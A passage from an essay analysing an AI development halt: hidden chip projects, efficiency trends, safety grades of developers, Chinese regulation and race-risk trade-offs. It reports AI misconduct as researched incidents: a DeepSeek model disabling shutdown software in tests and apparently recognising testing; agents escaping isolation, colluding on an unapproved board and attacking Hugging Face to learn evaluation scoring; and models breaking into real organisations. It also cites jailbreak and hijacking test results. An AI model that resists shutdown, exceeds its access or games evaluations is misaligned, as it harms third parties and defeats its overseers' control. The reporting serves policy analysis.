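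At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a ninefold gain takes two years. The government could also use better methods to reduce the number of chips it has to hide. The table shows how many chips it would need to finish the equivalent run within a year, and how much power they would draw. The last column assumes that a research ban slows the improvement to a factor of 1.5 per year, which is an invented figure.

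| Years since the halt began | Threefold yearly improvement | 1.5-fold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 chips, 59 MW | 40,000 chips, 59 MW |
| 1 | 13,000 chips, 20 MW | 26,000 chips, 40 MW |
| 2 | 4,400 chips, 7 MW | 18,000 chips, 26 MW |
| 3 | 1,500 chips, 2 MW | 12,000 chips, 18 MW |
| 4 | 500 chips, 0.7 MW | 7,800 chips, 12 MW |

With threefold improvement, the project drops below 10 MW after about 19 months, and satellites start to miss data centres at that size. After seven years, it would need only 16 chips, the number that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. With 1.5-fold improvement, the project stays above 10 MW for more than four years and takes about 19 years to shrink to 16 chips.

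This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady trend. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. They hope to confine the ban to work that advances general AI or weakens verification, and to exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

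A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook. It also can't directly stop the scientists inside a secret project. It would mainly deprive them of everybody else's discoveries.

Governments could instead limit the number of chips, but proposals differ on whether to do so. Plan A would let the legal stock of chips keep growing while holding back progress in algorithms. The rationale is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects, so each new chip at a monitored site reduces the share of chips that are hidden. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that this builds up "dry tinder" for a sudden jump in progress if the agreement collapsed.

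Scher and colleagues say that if countries destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the chip industry, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. The researchers would nevertheless keep existing chips, partly so that people could go on using today's AI. Destroying chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips is about 0.5% of today's stock, but it could be the largest in the world if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

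A long halt also leaves more time for political changes to end it. Alexander points out that START and its successor, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them. By his count, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last much longer in case the technical problems are hard.

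### A small secret project or large open ones

Without a halt, many developers would continue openly with far more chips than a secret project would have, so the danger of a secret project should be judged against that world rather than one in which nobody else is building AI. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how many years of improvements in methods a hidden project would need before it could do as much, in the same running time, as the open project could do immediately.

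| Hidden H100-equivalents | Open project's advantage | Wait at threefold yearly improvement | Wait at 1.5-fold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,700 times | 7 years | 19 years |
| 100,000 | 270 times | 5 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 18 times | 2.6 years | 7 years |

Even a successful cheat would therefore reach dangerous capabilities years later than open developers would have without a halt. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% of chips to remain hidden, and calculates that a project using them would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is closer to the slower column, though its model accounts for much more than the size of one training run.

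The faster column also overstates the secret project's likely progress, because the threefold rate comes from a large industry that shares many of its ideas and tests them on millions of chips. A halt would stop most of that work. Chinese developers now benefit from following American models, but a secret project would have no new leading models to follow. It would have to make its own discoveries with few chips, and it couldn't recruit openly or easily replace failed hardware.

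A secret laboratory would still have the research and open-weight models published before the halt, along with anything its government had stolen. If those models could already do most of the work of AI research, the laboratory might not need a leading developer to follow. Scher and colleagues consider this a reason to stop before anybody trains such a system, since a later agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The AI Futures Project also thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if its plan started after AI had begun to automate its own development.

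In the carbon comparison, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would correspond to a leakage rate of about 1.5%, if open developers would otherwise have used the rest for the work the treaty bans. A halt would then backfire only if each unit of secret work were about 67 times as dangerous as the open work it replaced. Critics can fairly reply that the total amount of work matters less than who finishes first. A laboratory with 100,000 chips would be far behind in an open race, but if it were the only one still running, it would eventually finish first if the halt lasted long enough and nobody found it.

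Governments may have to decide whether a suspected secret project is more dangerous than ending the halt. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so a halt could collapse even if both were complying. They therefore want inspectors to locate existing chips instead of relying on countries to declare them. If the halt ended because of an unfounded suspicion, the large developers would resume work with all the chips they had kept, starting the open race that the agreement had postponed.

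## Whether the developers who gain are less careful

Most restrictions would send work to well-known companies, many of which outsiders have tested or graded. Outsiders can check whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release, publishes a safety framework, makes its models hard to misuse, reports incidents, and ever withholds a model, as well as how it protects model weights. Nobody could check how carefully a secret project worked, which is one reason to fear such a project.

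### Grades for nine developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions isn't neutral, but a panel of seven experts did the grading. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. They judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

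| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
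| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three leading American developers scored far above every Chinese one. But xAI, which is also American, scored below the Chinese developers Zhipu and Alibaba, and the French developer Mistral came last. If OpenAI paused and its customers moved to xAI, the work would stay in the United States but go to a developer that scored lower than Zhipu.

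Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include harmful answers, poor privacy and missing watermarks. Both failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the institute thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership.

The grades depend a good deal on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing would get a poor grade. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company engaged with the institute's own survey. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, answered it.

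SemiAnalysis had the same difficulty when it looked for published safety results from nine large Chinese companies, as Arab48 reports. It listed 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and counted only specific findings on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, not general statements about safe training. It found results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was done. DeepSeek, for example, says that it does safety evaluations and adversarial testing, but this general description can't be matched to a particular release. SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions, so a company that published one good report on a large family of models would still look secretive.

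### Tests of the models

Testing the models relies less on disclosure. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", so the department had an interest in the outcome.

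A year later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Zhipu's model, and it resisted attacks designed for it longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

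CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters Zhipu uses in its own service. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, who could remove its refusals anyway, but it is less informative about how carefully Zhipu serves its own customers. The tests also don't measure how well a company protects its unreleased weights, though that matters less for a developer that publishes its weights.

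The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. It was also much less capable than the leading American models. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

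So for now, the models with the weakest safeguards can also do less damage. If a restriction let Moonshot reach the frontier, its models could do more damage, and they would need much better safeguards to be as safe as they are now.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that runs a platform monitoring the risks of frontier models, has reached broadly similar conclusions. An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk, while DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's became riskier and then improved. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, the platform's results by May 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

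In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model behaved better than earlier versions but, when warned that it was about to be shut down, disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, it did so in 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

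In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive said that the results pointed to problems common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek. Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in publishing that claim, but the American incidents of 2026 suggest he was right.

### Whether Chinese laboratories rush

ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese laboratories, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, tend to rush their models out. Few safety results are available when the models launch, which is consistent with this. A developer that is behind also has a motive to rush, because a model that trails by seven months quickly loses its appeal.

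But time before release is a poor measure of care. Suppose two laboratories each spend four weeks on safety tests, and one then waits another eight weeks until it has enough chips to serve customers. It releases its models after twelve weeks instead of four, but has done no extra testing. American laboratories also use their unreleased models for research, and several of the accidents of 2026 happened during that use.

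Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict their models. Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September and new limits on Kimi's help with offensive hacking in October. If the Kimi limits work, the July test of Kimi K3 no longer describes Moonshot's service. The limits can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### What Chinese law covers

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, and companies take them seriously. Besides the security assessment for public chatbots, China now has rules for AI companions that forbid virtual partners and family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

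Most of this concerns content. The China Media Project found that a set of draft "AI safety" standards included some protection for users but prioritized political security. Under these standards, developers would filter training data and question their models until the answers are acceptable. A chatbot that avoids every forbidden subject can still help someone break into a hospital's computers.

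On catastrophic risk, China relies mostly on guidance. The third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns that models might acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. American safety researchers worry about the same dangers. But the article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding duties for developers (*AI Safety in China #23*). CAICT, a state think tank, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February (Concordia AI), but its assessments appear to be voluntary, since companies are invited to register for them (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A major state-affiliated think tank has also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*).

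Beijing has also loosened rules that would have slowed its companies. After ChatGPT appeared, officials drafted a requirement that all training data comply with China's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set Chinese developers back by months, but it never took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the models were released openly.

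Chinese officials may be changing their minds. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, many of them in AI, and required companies to register such exports immediately (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). But the proposal could also be meant to keep Chinese methods away from foreign competitors. In July, when restrictions were only a rumour, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* couldn't tell which motive was behind them.

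The United States has no strong system to compare this with. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. The cyber testing set up by a June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk mainly through disclosure. The leading American companies' better grades therefore depend a lot on choices that the companies can reverse.

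### The unauthorized-access incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without authorization during tests or training. The largest known case was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

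Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that two released models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. UK AISI, the British government institute that helped test Kimi K3, also found that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

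The number of incidents a developer has depends partly on how many risky experiments it runs and how capable its agents are, so a higher count at the supposedly careful companies would not prove that they are the reckless ones. Suppose one laboratory runs a million agent tests and an agent escapes in one of every 100,000, while another runs 50,000 tests and an agent escapes in one of every 10,000. The first has ten incidents and the second has five, although the first is ten times as careful in each test. A less capable model may also try to break out and fail, leaving nothing to report.

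Differences in disclosure make the comparison even harder. OpenAI let METR investigate and publish, and Anthropic reported its own failures. A developer that publishes few safety results might not report an escape at all, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that it is careful. The leading American developers probably deserve their better grades on incident reporting.

These companies had more safety staff and better procedures than most of their competitors, but their agents still broke into other people's computers, which counts against them on containment. The institute's evidence for the index predates the July attack, and companies earn higher grades for their tests and frameworks, neither of which contained the agents.

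### How much a difference in care is worth

Evaluating the displacement claim requires knowing how much more dangerous each unit of work is when the developer who gains it does it, because that ratio determines how much leakage can occur before a restriction increases overall risk. The index ranks developers but doesn't provide this ratio. Anthropic's score is 5.7 times DeepSeek's, but this doesn't make DeepSeek's work 5.7 times as dangerous, because danger need not fall in proportion to the score.

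The ratio depends on how well precautions work as well as who takes them. Suppose a piece of work would be equally dangerous at two companies if neither took precautions.

| Share of the danger removed by the leader's precautions | Share removed by the follower's | Follower's risk relative to the leader's | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5 times | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 2 times | 50% |
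| 30% | 10% | 1.3 times | 78% |

In the first row, the leader has nearly solved the problem, so moving the work to a follower would be a serious loss. In the last row, the leader tries three times as hard for a similar model, but neither company's precautions are very effective, so it matters less which of them does the work.

The first row may be closer to the truth for misuse by customers. Filters and refusals stop many requests, and American models blocked far more of them in CAISI's biology tests. The last row looks more plausible for loss of control. No company scored above D+ for existential safety in the index, and the reviewers called even constructive attempts "entirely inadequate." Someone who agrees with them has more reason to worry about anyone building the most powerful systems soon than about which company does it. The displacement argument is therefore most persuasive to people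 who think leading American developers already know how to make such systems safe.

### Accidents and misuse by the winner

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI may worry that a careless developer will lose control of its AI, or that a government will keep control of the AI and use it for repression or war. Good engineering reduces the first danger but may increase the second, since a government can rely more on a system that follows instructions.

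*Red Lines*, a June 2026 CNAS report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, describes a "serious and growing threat" and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* highlights the political and ideological controls on generative AI inside the country. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that one DeepSeek model generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The content rules that make Chinese developers look well regulated are therefore part of what these critics fear.

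American developers also work with their military. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract over it. But when asked about its AI's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used. Alibaba and Zhipu deny American allegations that they have military ties. Safety indexes can't settle how much worse a Chinese victory would be, because that is mostly a judgement about governments.

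A restriction can reduce the risk that developers lose control of AI while increasing the risk that they misuse it. Suppose someone thinks that an American winner of the AI race has a 10% chance of losing control and a 2% chance of seriously misusing AI, and that a Chinese winner has a 15% chance of losing control and a 20% chance of seriously misusing it. An American slowdown lowers the American risk of losing control to 5% but doubles China's chance of winning.

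| | Without the slowdown | With it |
|---|---|---|
| China wins | 10% | 20% |
| The winner loses control | 10.5% | 7% |
| The winner misuses AI | 3.8% | 5.6% |

With these invented figures, the slowdown is worthwhile unless misuse by the winner is about twice as bad as losing control. People who think a loss of control would kill everyone will favour the slowdown, and people who think that danger is exaggerated will not. Chip controls tend to have the opposite effects. They reduce the danger of misuse by Beijing by making a Chinese victory less likely, but they may increase the chance of an accident if they push whoever is behind to take more risks.

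Abiri separately discusses the danger that small groups could use AI to make biological weapons. This danger depends less on which developer wins the race than on how many release models that can help such groups. If a restriction moved work from closed models to open-weight ones, the danger could grow even if the developers who gained the work never overtook their rivals.

### Position in the race

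How careful a developer is may depend more on whether it is leading or behind than on its country. The three leaders, all American, averaged 2.32 in the index. Among the followers, the Western companies Meta, xAI and Mistral averaged 0.77, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 0.74.

Six followers are too few to prove this, and there is no Chinese leader to compare with the American ones. Leaders also have more money for safety teams and more reason to test for dangerous capabilities, because their models are more likely to have them. Anthropic may not have become careful by leading, since its founders cared about safety before the company was a leader.

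Leading developers also relax their rules when competitors get close. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and some cited their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

If how careful developers are depends on their position in the race, a restriction changes how careful both sides are. An American laboratory that lost its lead could become as hurried as the followers are now, and Anthropic's current policy would allow the company to stop delaying a risky model once it no longer had a significant lead. This is a better argument for protecting the American lead than the claim that Chinese developers are careless by nature, and it applies equally to a lead lost to xAI.

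A Chinese developer that took the lead would have more time for safety work and more dangerous models to test, but it is unclear whether it would use the time. ByteDance set up a new safety department in 2026, and Xi Jinping said at a summit in Washington that September that AI must stay under human control. But Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to slow anything down at the summit. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government with that view has little reason to let its leading company wait.
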